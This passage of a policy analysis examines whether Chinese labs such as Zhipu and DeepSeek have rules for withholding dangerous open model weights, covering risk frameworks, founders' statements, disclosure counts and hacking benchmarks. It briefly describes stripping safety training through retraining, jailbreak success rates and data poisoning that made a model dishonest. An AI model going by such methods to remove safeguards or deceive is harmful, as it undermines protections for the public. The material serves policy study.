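A private threshold would solve part of this problem, because Zhipu's staff could apply it. The Seoul text allows companies to keep some details from the public when disclosure would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information, but they should still share those details with trusted actors, including their home governments. Zhipu might have told the Chinese authorities where its limit lies, which would fit its answer about notifying regulators. But the exception covers only details of how a company carries out its promises. It can't reasonably excuse a company from publishing a framework,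 since signatories agreed to publish one to show that they had kept their other promises.

The better conclusion is that the stop rule binds Zhipu, but outsiders can apply it only to flagrant cases. In less serious cases, they can point to the missing framework as a breach, since it has a deadline and is easy to check, but they can't show that any particular GLM release broke the Seoul commitments. The same is true of MiniMax and 01.AI as long as they have no published thresholds.

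Publishing a framework doesn't guarantee that a company will stick to it. The Seoul text lets companies change their approach if they explain the change publicly. The Future of Life Institute found in 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned earlier promises to pause. Critics could object because they could compare the old wording with the new. If Zhipu has relaxed a private threshold in the same way, nobody outside the company would know, except perhaps its regulator.

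## Risk frameworks from Chinese research institutes and standards bodies

In November 2026, Zhipu put its name to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026), which looks much like the framework it had promised in Seoul. Three of the eight contributors are from Zhipu and five are from Concordia AI. The paper recommends that developers suspend the release of any model that crosses a red line, and that they judge open weights by what an attacker could turn them into. These recommendations are closer to a withholding condition than anything in the two pledges Zhipu has signed, but they are addressed to developers in general, and Zhipu does not promise to follow them.

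The red lines come from a broader framework that Concordia AI wrote with Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute that also publishes models. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, has issued a separate series of frameworks. A developer could borrow a rule on weights from any of these texts that contains one.

### Red lines and yellow lines

The basic idea appeared in *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), a paper that guides the laboratory's safety work. A red line marks an extreme risk, and a yellow line marks a lower level of ability that serves as an early warning. Models below the yellow line need only basic testing, while models above it need stricter checks. The paper presents the yellow line as an addition to policies such as Anthropic's.

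In July 2025, the laboratory and Concordia AI turned this into the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which sorts models into green, yellow and red zones. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), a developer whose model approaches a yellow line should add protection and oversight before going further. Crossing a red line can lead to restrictions on developing the model or releasing it publicly. One red line in biology is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents", and the framework pairs it with two existing tests of biological knowledge and laboratory skills, WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench.

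This red line describes an ability but sets no threshold for it. Any model that explains biology well lowers some barrier a little, so a developer still has to decide how large a reduction is unacceptable and which test score would show it. The wording "can lead to restrictions" also allows the developer to release the model anyway.

The two organisations issued version 2.0 in July 2026. It sets red lines for cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, large-scale manipulation, and loss of human control over AI. Tse and colleagues point out that many of its measures assume the developer still controls the model after release. In the yellow zone, for example, the developer is supposed to check users' identities, filter the model's inputs and outputs, and monitor where people deploy it. None of these measures works on a downloaded copy, so Concordia AI and Zhipu wrote the November document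 as a companion for open weights.

### What the zones mean for open weights

The companion keeps the three zones and changes what follows from each.

| Zone | When a model belongs there | What happens to the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even for uncensored or maliciously retrained versions | Full release |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with measures by the developer and by hosting platforms | Staged or restricted release, for instance to vetted researchers, or hosted access while the developer evaluates publication |
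| Red | The model crosses a red line in a particular field | Suspension or postponement, pending re-evaluation |

Under the green row, a developer may go straight to full release only if it would accept the risk from the most dangerous version of the model that others could make.

The yellow row is harder to interpret because a staged release normally ends with the weights being public. Something should change before that last step to justify it, but the developer has few ways to change the model. Tse and colleagues consider safety training the only safeguard that still applies after release, and an attacker can undo it with a few harmful examples, which the model itself can be made to write. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is among the most durable protections they review, but a company has to do that before it trains the model. If it learns only after training that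 a model is yellow, it can gather more evidence or give defenders time to prepare. The document does not specify what evidence would be enough, so the yellow zone could mean that the company delays publication by two weeks or never publishes the weights.

The action in the red row is to suspend "release", which is broader than withholding weights. It is unclear from the table whether a developer could still offer a red-zone model through hosted access. A developer that wanted to keep some revenue would probably interpret the yellow zone broadly.

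### Where the threshold lies

Tse and colleagues argue that a model should count as crossing a threshold at a lower level of ability if its weights are public. They base this on how much danger the release creates and how well society can withstand the resulting harm. The danger depends on what the model can do, who could misuse it, and where people will run it. Society can withstand more if, for example, companies that sell synthetic DNA screen their orders. A model crosses the threshold when the danger exceeds what society can withstand.

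The argument for a lower threshold is sound. Once a developer uploads a model's weights, anyone can download them, including teams with as much money and computing power as the developer. Those teams can remove the safeguards and upload the modified model for people who lack the skill to do it themselves. On a hosted service, the developer can at least try to keep such teams out.

But the document gives no figure for how much lower the threshold should be, and it's not clear which measure of the model's ability the developer should compare with it. The lower threshold applies to a model's ability "as released", before any retraining. Elsewhere, Tse and colleagues want developers to measure the most that a well-resourced attacker could get out of the weights. A company that has run that test could argue that it has already accounted for retraining and doesn't need to lower the threshold too.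 This would be only partly right, since an open model also has more potential misusers and nobody can cut off their access.

The fourth consideration is even less suitable for a rule. The same model can be above or below the threshold depending on "the resilience of the receiving society at the time of release", but weights on a public website have no single receiving society. A country with good hospitals and well-defended networks may cope with a model that would do great damage elsewhere, and the developer can't limit downloads to that country. Setting the threshold by the least resilient country would make sense, but Tse and colleagues don't propose this, and a developer could set it by its own country instead.

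Tse and colleagues also base the amount of testing on how a model compares with the best closed models. A release that surpasses them gets the most intensive evaluation, an outside audit and continuous monitoring afterwards. One that matches them gets standardised tests, and one well below them gets only simplified evaluation and industry self-governance. As closed models improve, a model with the same dangerous ability moves into a lighter category. Wallace and colleagues described this weakness of marginal risk for gpt-oss. Tse and colleagues are aware of it, and ask developers to review periodically whether many small increases in risk have changed the right threshold. They don't suggest how often to do this, or how large the total increase would have to be.

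### The test and the decision

The document is strongest on testing. Tse and colleagues say that developers must retrain a model adversarially before publishing it. They say auditors should have full access to the weights, because someone who can only type prompts will underestimate what an attacker could do. The tests should also cover other kinds of tampering, such as merging the model with another one or editing its internal values directly. A company should retest the affected parts after any material change, including a change in how it plans to release the model. This would prevent a developer from testing a model for hosted access and then publishing its weights based on the same results.

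There is much less detail on who decides. The general framework has risk committees, review boards and lines of accountability, and the companion calls these necessary for open weights too, but it doesn't specify who in the company puts a model in a zone or who can overrule that person. Tse and colleagues want developers to publish model cards, technical reports and evaluation data alongside the weights. If a company withholds the weights, there is no release for these documents to accompany, so it could put a model in the red zone without telling anyone.

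A usable condition needs a test, a trigger, an action and a decision-maker. The document has a good test and specifies an action. Its trigger is incomplete because the red lines name fields and outcomes, but the document does not say how large the adjustment for open weights should be. It also does not say who makes the decision.

### What Zhipu has agreed to

Zhipu's Seoul promise was to set thresholds for itself. Its employees have since co-written a public document on severe risks that includes thresholds, tests and consequences, so one could argue that Zhipu has kept the promise, late. But the November document "does not offer definitive answers" and describes what developers should do without distinguishing Zhipu from any other. Zhipu would have most of a framework of its own if it published a short statement that it will apply the zones to every GLM model, with test scores for the red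 lines.

The document's only example of a Zhipu release is GLM-5.3, from August 2026. Tse and colleagues cite it to illustrate staged release. Selected security partners evaluated the model first, then access widened, and the weights came last. They don't put GLM-5.3 in a zone or report what the evaluations found. The release came three months before the document, so it can't show that Zhipu follows these rules, but it may show that the rules describe what Zhipu was already willing to do.

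Co-authorship still matters. If Zhipu publishes its next model without having retrained it for misuse, critics can now point out that its own staff called this step necessary. That would be embarrassing for Zhipu, but not a breach. Critics can't make the same argument against DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot, which have no contributors on the document.

### The laboratory's own tests

Shanghai AI Laboratory published its first tests in July 2025, together with the general framework. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) covers seven areas of risk, and none of the models crossed a red line in any of them. Nor did any cross the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research by AI systems. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion. According to the abstract, the researchers could not rule out that most models also belonged in the yellow zone for biology and chemistry.

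In February 2026, the laboratory released version 1.5 of its report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which examined thirteen models, seven with open weights and six without. Six of the open models were Chinese: Kimi K2, GLM-4.7, MiniMax-M2.1, a Qwen3 model from Alibaba, and one each from ByteDance and Tencent. The list includes no models from DeepSeek or the laboratory itself.

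For the cyber tests, Liu and colleagues expanded a set of simulated networks to 32 environments, 17 of them new, and had AI agents try to attack them. They also gave agents hacking puzzles from an existing benchmark. The agents quickly solved puzzles of low to medium difficulty but consistently failed those that required long planning or complex reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). When a first attempt failed, the agents rarely found another way.

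In another experiment, the researchers added misleading examples to the data used for further training. A share of 1 to 5% was enough to make a model dishonest on unrelated subjects. This matters for open weights because a business could accidentally spoil a downloaded model's behaviour by adapting it with slightly faulty data, and the original developer wouldn't notice. The report's results on persuasion were more encouraging, with a new training method reducing shifts of opinion by up to 62.36%. But reminding agents to be safe gave only superficial protection against bad habits they picked up while working.

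Version 1.5 updates five of the seven areas but leaves out biology and chemistry, where the laboratory had been least able to rule out the yellow zone. The hacking results are also already out of date. Testing ended on 31 January 2026, so the report covers GLM-4.7 but not GLM-5.2 or GLM-5.3.

These results could not have affected whether the models were released, because Liu and colleagues chose models that were already available. The report is useful as a survey of the models in circulation. The laboratory cites the growing use of open models as one reason for the update. By late 2025, open models accounted for about a third of the text that passed through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models.

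The laboratory wrote the red lines and decides whether to upload its own models, so it would be the obvious first developer to apply the framework. Its safety team lists three items under AI45Lab's *Publications*: the framework, the technical report on it, and a further safety report. None is described as a pre-release assessment of one of the laboratory's own models, though such an assessment may exist internally or in papers accompanying individual models.

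There is also little evidence of adoption elsewhere. A Tsinghua University page about *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) says that "international AI safety institutions" have adopted it, but doesn't name any. Even if institutes use the tests in their research, only a developer can adopt a rule about publishing weights. The framework is an example that developers are not obliged to follow.

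### TC260's governance frameworks

TC260 is closer to the state. It works under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and drafts many of the country's technical standards for AI. It has issued an AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024.

The first version identifies the relevant dangers. In TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024), the committee warns that AI could make it much easier for non-experts to design or obtain nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and that it could find and exploit software flaws automatically. It recommends several measures against such misuse:

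- Developers should keep sensitive data about these weapons out of the training material.
- Providers should remove functions that people might abuse, and limit a service to its intended purpose.
- They should become better at tracing what their systems end up being used for.
- AI systems above a certain level of computing and reasoning ability should be registered, and should have safety protection from design to maintenance.

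The first measure suits open weights well because it applies before the model exists. A company that publishes weights can do little to implement the second and third. The fourth is the closest to a capability threshold, but TC260 gives no number, and a system that reaches it has to be registered and protected rather than withheld.

Another clause could prevent a company from uploading model weights. Under it, companies that provide models "externally" should comply with export controls, and posting weights on an international website arguably counts as providing them to other countries. The clause applies regardless of safety test results, and it leaves the conditions to other rules, such as the draft export rules of October 2026.

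Version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2025, classifies risks in more detail and adds principles for grading them, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. Lin (2025), in *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management*, lists "leading enterprises" among those who helped draft Version 2.0.

According to Tse and colleagues, TC260 wants developers and open-source communities to agree on common rules, tell users about the risks and responsibilities that come with a downloaded model, and specify prohibited uses. Tse and colleagues attribute this to version 2.0 but cite version 3.0, so it may come from either. Either way, these duties apply once a developer has decided to publish a model.

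TC260 released version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that companies as well as research institutes helped draft it. A commentary in the Korean newspaper OhmyNews, *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, describes five grades of risk and a new set of rules for AI agents. Each agent should have its own identity and as few permissions as possible, and a human should approve its high-risk actions. According to the commentary, the American debate is mainly about how powerful a model is, whereas China regulates what AI does. If that is right, the Chinese approach suits hosted services better than published weights, because a developer about to publish weights has to judge the model's abilities before anyone has used it.

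Under the four-part test, the first version of TC260's framework includes a threshold but doesn't set its level, and it contains no instruction to withhold weights. The requests to open-source developers that Tse and colleagues describe don't include one either. It's unclear whether the Open-Source Safety Initiative for Large Models, which CAICT and partners announced in July 2025, goes further.

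None of the three versions is law. Law firm Haynes Boone's *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework* calls the first non-binding, and China's foreign ministry spoke of "recommendations" when it presented the third, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026). They may still matter more to a Chinese company than the laboratory's zones do. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes version 1.0 as a toolbox whose main value was preparing for more detailed rules, and OhmyNews traces a path from the framework to national standards, then industry rules, then company practice. If TC260 added a level of hacking ability to its grades and tied it to the publication of weights, that path could turn the recommendation into an obligation for every Chinese developer,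 including those that have signed no pledge.

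## What Liang Wenfeng and other founders have said about staying open

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has been much more definite about open release than any of the pledges and frameworks. In July 2024 he told an interviewer that DeepSeek would not go closed-source. In May 2026, according to a leaked transcript, he told investors that the model DeepSeek publishes is the same one it runs itself. If both statements are promises, DeepSeek has ruled out the most useful form of withholding, offering a dangerous model only on its own servers.

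### The 2024 interview

ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* is an English translation of the first interview. Waves, a sub-brand of the Chinese business news site 36Kr, published the original in July 2024, soon after DeepSeek's V2 model set off a price war in China. The interviewer said that OpenAI and Mistral had moved from open to closed models and asked whether DeepSeek would do the same. Liang replied, "We will not change to closed source." He said DeepSeek thought it more important to have a strong technical ecosystem first.

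The word "first" makes Liang's reason for staying open weaker than his promise to do so, because a company that stays open to build an ecosystem has less reason to once the ecosystem exists. Liang didn't say he would reconsider at that point, but he didn't give a reason that would still apply either.

Liang also said in the interview that a closed model protects a company only temporarily, since OpenAI's secrecy had not stopped others from catching up. He said DeepSeek's lasting advantage was its team, which learns by doing the work. Open source and published papers, he said, "do not cost us anything". He considered open source more cultural than commercial, because engineers enjoy seeing other people build on their ideas and contributing earns the company respect. He also hoped that DeepSeek could concentrate on the underlying models while other companies built products on them.

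All of this concerns DeepSeek, its staff and Chinese industry. Liang may well be right that the company loses nothing by publishing, but he leaves out the harm to others, such as a hospital whose network could be attacked using the weights. The interviewer asked about competition but not misuse, which was less pressing in 2024, when models were much worse at hacking. According to ChinaTalk's introduction, DeepSeek's mission statement doesn't mention safety or the stakes for humanity either, only curiosity about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do most mental work as well as people can.

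### The leaked transcript

The investor meeting took place online in May 2026 and lasted nearly four hours, as DeepSeek was raising outside money for the first time. Sinocism (2026), which translated one Chinese version of the transcript, puts the total at more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion), including 20 billion yuan from Liang himself. Accounts of the meeting spread on Chinese social media in July. Feng (2026) reported in the South China Morning Post that DeepSeek had not officially confirmed the document's authenticity.

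Several versions of Liang's reported remarks to investors exist. On 22 July, the Chinese outlet Elsewhere published *梁文锋四小时投资人会议上都说了什么？* (2026), a collection of 52 remarks from various sources, and warned that some of the wording might differ from the original. Tencent Tech arranged 118 passages by topic. Wu (2026) gives Tencent Tech's passages in English with a commentary in *Revisiting Liang Wenfeng’s Four-Hour Transcript From a 2030 Vantage Point*, but does not verify that the meeting took place. Momentum Works' *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s fundraising meeting* translates only thirteen selected questions and answers. The fullest Chinese text is a PDF laid out as a dialogue, with a note that neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed it.

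The meeting almost certainly happened, and the leaked text probably gives the gist of what Liang said. According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, the leak reportedly made him so angry that he paused a new funding round and postponed plans to list the company's shares, which would be an odd reaction to a fabricated text. The state-owned outlet Yicai also covered his remarks, and Reuters relayed its account, but Yicai was working from a transcript too, so neither report is independent confirmation.

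Individual words are less reliable. In Wu's English version, Liang describes restraint as giving some things up in exchange for others, and then says, "Not open-sourcing is the same". Taken literally, he was telling investors that DeepSeek had decided to hold its models back. Wu suspects a transcription error, and the Chinese versions support this. The PDF has 开源这个事，其实也是一样的, "open-sourcing is actually the same", and Elsewhere has 开源就是让利, "open-sourcing means giving up profit". A company gives up profit by publishing its weights, so the sentence only makes sense without the "not".

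Another sentence is harder to correct. In a passage about open source, the PDF has Liang saying that "at present" DeepSeek "won't press people" (不会逼人), which makes no sense in that context. 逼人 sounds a little like 闭源 ("closed source"), so he may have said that DeepSeek would not go closed at present, though this is only a guess. If so, the statement is more limited than the one he made in 2024.

### What he told the investors

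In his most general statement, Liang said that DeepSeek would open-source its models and that its strongest one would probably be open too. The word rendered here as "probably" is 可能, which can mean anything from "possibly" to "probably". Wu translates it as "may", and Reuters reported that DeepSeek was "likely" to keep its most advanced models open. All three wordings are weaker than "we will not change to closed source".

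Liang justified staying open partly by saying that DeepSeek's vision requires open source and partly by arguing that it doesn't hurt business. DeepSeek prices access to its models so that a new server pays for itself in about ten months. He equated this with a sixfold profit, which fits a server that lasts five years. At that price, he said, other companies can't make money by running DeepSeek's published models, because their costs are higher. If DeepSeek wanted a hundredfold profit, a competitor could download the weights and undercut it. In Liang's account, openness therefore depends on DeepSeek limiting its profits rather than on how dangerous its models are.

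Liang made the statement about using the same model in response to investors' worry that a company with far more users, such as Tencent, could run DeepSeek's open model and take its chatbot customers. He answered that this had not happened, and that DeepSeek deployed the same model it published. He said the company would not open-source a somewhat worse model and deploy a better one itself. Elsewhere's compilation includes this remark in nearly the same words, so it doesn't depend on a single version.

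Liang's one worry about what others would do with the weights was that they might get some details wrong, making the model perform badly or cost too much to run. He offered to help anyone who had trouble, including competitors such as Alibaba, Zhipu and Moonshot, and to explain how to reproduce DeepSeek's results. He was plainly thinking of companies using the model rather than attackers misusing it.

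### No mention of danger

In the Chinese PDF, Liang never discusses misuse, hacking, biological weapons or AI regulation, and he makes no exception to openness for a dangerous model. ChinaTalk also says that the dangers of AGI "never come up" in the leaked minutes. The greatest risk Liang identifies is that staff might leave. He regards hallucination, a model's tendency to make things up, as a product problem that DeepSeek will fix but not prioritize. He touches on legal restrictions when he says that DeepSeek can buy some "noncompliant" chips. He says that he and his colleagues founded the company with great goodwill towards the world, but he explains this as making AI useful and affordable.

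Liang hopes that a model able to keep learning will eventually develop its own successor, and he expects AI to speed up AI research well before then. He mentions only the advantages of both, chiefly that DeepSeek would reach AGI sooner and with less work. Shanghai AI Laboratory, by contrast, lists uncontrolled AI research by AI systems among the severe risks it tests for.

Transcription errors obscure the other point. An investor asked about a coding agent catching up with what the text calls the "office" and "MILES" or "MIS" level. Momentum Works takes the second name to be DeepSeek's own training software, but it makes little sense for DeepSeek to catch up with its own software. The names are more likely mishearings of Anthropic's models Opus and Mythos, since another investor asks about matching "O4.7". Liang replied that reaching the first level was fairly certain and that the second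 was only a goal. Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview from general release and given it to selected organisations for defensive security work. If this reading is right, Liang was discussing whether DeepSeek could match a model that an American competitor considered too capable at hacking to release generally, and neither he nor the investor asked what DeepSeek would then do with the weights.

Liang told investors who were about to own part of DeepSeek, at length, why it publishes its models, and he did not name a model that it would hold back. That omission is weaker evidence than it looks that DeepSeek has no conditions for withholding one. People raising money don't usually dwell on the harm their product could do, and the investors asked about chips, profits and timelines. The text is also incomplete. Some sentences break off, the connection failed while Liang was talking about open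 source, and somebody replaced a company's name with asterisks and may have removed other things. DeepSeek could have an internal rule that nobody brought up.

### When a model is too dangerous to publish

Suppose DeepSeek tests a new model and concludes that it shouldn't publish the weights. If it has promised to publish the same model it deploys, it has these options.

| What DeepSeek does | Does it keep the promise? | Result |
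|---|---|---|
| Publishes the weights and hosts the model | Yes | Anyone can retrain a copy, and DeepSeek can't recall it |
| Hosts the model and withholds the weights | No | DeepSeek can monitor users and switch the model off |
| Does neither | Yes | DeepSeek earns nothing from its best model |
| Weakens the model, then publishes and hosts the weaker version | Yes | Safety depends on whether attackers can restore the lost ability |
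| Uses the model only inside the company | Depends on what "deploy" covers | Outsiders may never learn that the model exists |

The promise to stay open forbids a lab from hosting a model without publishing its weights, which would often be the sensible choice. A lab that keeps the promise must either publish a model it considers dangerous or give up the income from it, so caution costs the lab as much as it would under a rule that allowed only release or no release.

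Delaying publication doesn't solve the problem. Liang gave no timetable, so DeepSeek could host a model for a month before publishing the weights and still say the hosted and published models were the same. But if it has to publish eventually, it can't withhold the weights because of anything it learns during that month.

Whether DeepSeek could withhold a dangerous model without breaking its word may depend on what Liang meant by "deploy". He was answering a question about competition for users, so 自己部署, "deploy ourselves", most naturally means running a model for customers. On that reading, DeepSeek could keep a dangerous model for its own researchers and publish a weaker one. It might want to do so because Liang also told the investors, in Momentum Works' translation, that the first goal of DeepSeek's models is to be useful to DeepSeek. A strong model that helps build the next one would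 be valuable even if no customer used it. If "deploy" also covers internal use, DeepSeek would have to stop using the dangerous model altogether, and it is hard to believe Liang meant to promise that.

When a company publishes the same model it sells, researchers can examine the system that customers rely on, and the public doesn't get an inferior copy. But DeepSeek would keep nearly all of these benefits if it withheld only models that cross a stated capability threshold. It would rarely withhold a model, and it could announce each time it did.

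### A promise or a business strategy?

Liang's consistency is the best reason to treat his statements as a commitment. He said much the same in public in 2024 and in private to investors two years later, even though the investors might have preferred to hear that DeepSeek would charge for exclusive access to its best models. He also said that DeepSeek truly intended to be open, whereas another company, whose name is masked with asterisks, seemed to open its models because it had to.

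Most of Liang's 2026 statements nevertheless seem to describe a strategy that works. The Chinese 不会 can mean "will not" or "would not", so his sentence about a weaker model may describe a habit. As evidence, he said that a year of publishing models had not hurt DeepSeek's own chatbot. He was more careful about the future, saying that the strongest model will "probably" be open and that he thinks openness is sustainable in the long run, or at least that DeepSeek plans to stay open.

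Liang also told the investors that the stability of the team was the only thing on which DeepSeek could not compromise. Openness helps keep the team together because the staff are proud of it, but that makes it a means to an end. If a dangerous release threatened to drive people away, the same priority could favour withholding the weights.

Liang has already dropped one of his principles. Sinocism's translation describes the funding round as a break with his earlier line of "no fundraising, no IPO, no commercialization". He had told Waves only that DeepSeek had no short-term plans to raise money, so he didn't break his word in that interview. But he evidently adjusts his policies when circumstances change, and the development of a model that can do serious harm would be a considerable change.

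The 2024 statement is best understood as a public declaration of intent, and the 2026 remarks as an explanation of strategy that DeepSeek has never confirmed. Withholding a dangerous model would therefore not break a formal pledge. Liang's main argument would also allow it. He told investors that he saw no benefit in closed models, but he could come to see one in keeping a powerful hacking tool from people who would retrain it for crime.

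It is less clear how DeepSeek would make such a decision. Liang said that the company runs on consensus, that his power to steer it is limited, and that nobody had ever written its vision down. Wu comments that a few dozen people who have worked together for years may know what is off-limits without being told, but that a larger company has to put its limits in writing. This applies to model weights too. An unwritten understanding that DeepSeek wouldn't publish something terrible may work while everybody agrees on what is terrible, but an employee who disagrees has nothing to appeal to.

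### Yao Shunyu's threshold

Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said at an event in Hong Kong in November 2026 that the cyber ability of models, and soon their biological ability, would reach "a threshold where it's actually possible to do harm" (Ding and Anderson, Bloomberg, November 2026). Yao previously worked for OpenAI, whose policy sets capability thresholds in both fields.

His warning contains part of a trigger because he names two abilities and the order in which he expects them to become dangerous. He also refers to harm in absolute terms, which avoids the weakness that Wallace and colleagues described in marginal risk.

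But in the quoted remark Yao doesn't specify the level of harm. People already do harm with open models, and Ding and Anderson mention the security company CrowdStrike's finding that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. Yao presumably meant harm on a larger scale, or harm by people who couldn't otherwise cause it, and the threshold would differ depending on which he meant. He was also making a prediction, and he doesn't say in the remark how Tencent would recognise the threshold or that it would withhold a model's weights on reaching it. The framework that Zhipu's employees co-wrote, by contrast, does attach a consequence to its red lines.

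Tencent had reduced the cyber abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it that month. This approach can work only as long as the company can remove enough of the dangerous ability and attackers can't restore it. Xiaojian Li, the founder of the safety firm Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing offensive hacking material from the training data was a good compromise between cost and effectiveness, but that no existing method could completely eliminate a model's risk. Once weakening a model is no longer enough, Tencent would have to decide whether to withhold the weights, and Yao did not indicate in the warning what it would choose.

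## How much Chinese labs test and disclose before publishing weights

Yao's threshold, or any other, can stop a release only if someone tests the model before its weights are published. A developer could promise to withhold any model above a certain level of hacking ability, never test for hacking, and publish every model without knowingly breaking its promise. Testing only whether the model refuses harmful requests wouldn't help much, since users can remove this behavior once they have the weights.

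In October 2026, the Californian research firm SemiAnalysis reported that only nine of 857 models from nine leading Chinese developers had a published safety result by the day they launched. The companies may have run many more tests privately, and they could use those results to decide whether to withhold weights under an internal rule. But outsiders couldn't tell whether a company had such a rule or what it measured.

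### The SemiAnalysis count

The review covers models that Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax and StepFun released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The figures come from *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express.

| What SemiAnalysis found | Releases | Share of 857 |
|---|---|---|
| A published safety result for that specific model | 31 | 3.6% |
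| Such a result at or before launch (included in the 31) | 9 | 1.1% |
| No safety disclosure | 813 | 94.9% |

That leaves 13 releases, which presumably came with a safety statement too general to count.

Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) has the fullest account of SemiAnalysis's method. SemiAnalysis listed 741 product models and 116 research models, recording each one's release date, licence and weight availability. It then searched model cards, release notes and technical reports for a number or a substantive finding about harmful output, ways round the safeguards, privacy, refusals or dangerous abilities. A developer's claim that it had evaluated a model or trained it to be safe didn't count. SemiAnalysis also didn't apply a flagship model's result to its other sizes and versions.

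This last rule lowers the share considerably. A developer that releases a model in ten sizes and publishes a thorough test of only the largest gets credit for one release in ten. The smaller versions are usually less capable, so the missing tests are less worrying than 3.6% suggests. But the count can also overstate testing, because a single score for offensive language counts as much as a full set of tests on biological weapons. Some of the 31 results may therefore be useless for deciding whether to withhold weights.

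The developers' individual shares differ, but SemiAnalysis warned against using them to rank the companies by safety because the companies name and count model versions differently. Two companies with the same habits could have very different shares if one released a model in a single size and the other released one in eight. The totals also include models that developers never offered for download, so they don't show how many open-weight releases came with a test.

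SemiAnalysis also said that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with publicly disclosed tests spanning hacking, biological risks and loss of human control. This could be true even if a developer had published results for hacking alone, but it means that readers could not have checked any leading Chinese model against red lines in all three fields, such as those in the framework from Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI.

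SemiAnalysis's count shows that disclosure is rare in China, but without comparable figures for American developers, it doesn't show how much rarer it is than in the United States. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports for some of their major launches, but a count of every small version and research model since 2021 would probably show that they, too, published reports for a low share of their models.

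SemiAnalysis also cautioned that finding no result doesn't prove that a company ran no test. Seven of the nine developers, counting ByteDance's subsidiary, signed the AI Safety Commitments, promising to red-team their models before every release. If they have kept that promise since December 2024, they must have many unpublished results.

### What developers report about their own tests

Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* reports that DeepSeek's technical papers include a figure showing that jailbreaks (prompts meant to get round a model's refusals) succeeded against its model up to three times as often as against comparable models from Alibaba, Anthropic and OpenAI. DeepSeek said that a "risk control system" solved the problem.

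This is a real, quantitative test, but it measures how easily the model can be made to comply, not how much harm it could then help someone do. A model that never refuses may still be harmless because it knows little about weapons. Retraining may also make a model very dangerous even if it refused reliably before. DeepSeek's remedy doesn't protect open weights, since it presumably runs only on DeepSeek's own service.

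Later releases don't seem to have come with more detail. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, states that DeepSeek did no documented safety testing before it published the weights of V3.2. Arab48 reports that DeepSeek says in a general document on how it trains its models that it evaluates their safety, attacks them to find weaknesses and develops internal systems for managing risk. SemiAnalysis didn't count statements like these because they can't be matched to a specific model.

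Zhipu has described more relevant work, telling the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that before releasing its flagship model, it had trained versions of it to excel at dangerous tasks. In December 2025, the institute credited Zhipu and xAI with sharing more about their risk assessments than before. Its reviewers thought that companies' disclosures in general still neglected key risks and that outside evaluators were not truly independent.

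Six months later, Zhipu released GLM-5.2, calling it the strongest open model on standard coding benchmarks and placing it roughly between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. But CAISI notes that Zhipu reported no benchmark results of its own for hacking, safeguards, or resistance to attacks that hijack AI agents. Coding and hacking draw on many of the same skills, so Zhipu had an obvious reason to test for both.

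None of these disclosures specifies a result that would have stopped the release. OpenAI's account of gpt-oss did, at least roughly, because it compared a retrained model with a threshold that OpenAI had already published. However, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Zhipu delayed the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks of testing.

It's hard to infer much when a lab publishes no safety results. A lab with good results would probably publish them, which suggests that many of the others either ran no tests or didn't get good results. But a lab might also keep a high hacking score private because it could attract criminals as well as regulators. It could still publish its threshold for hacking ability and report whether the model had crossed it, without describing the attacks.

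### What outsiders found in GLM-5.2

Zhipu published the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI (2026) finished its assessment on 8 July and published it on 17 July, a month after the upload. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own servers, so it tested the same weights that any other user could download.

In the table, ExploitBench measures how far a model gets towards taking control of a machine using 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. CTF-Archive consists of 285 difficult hacking puzzles. PortBench tests whether a model can rewrite a program in another language, and GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions. The other three models are closed and American. All figures are percentages and come from CAISI.

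| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| GPQA Diamond | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

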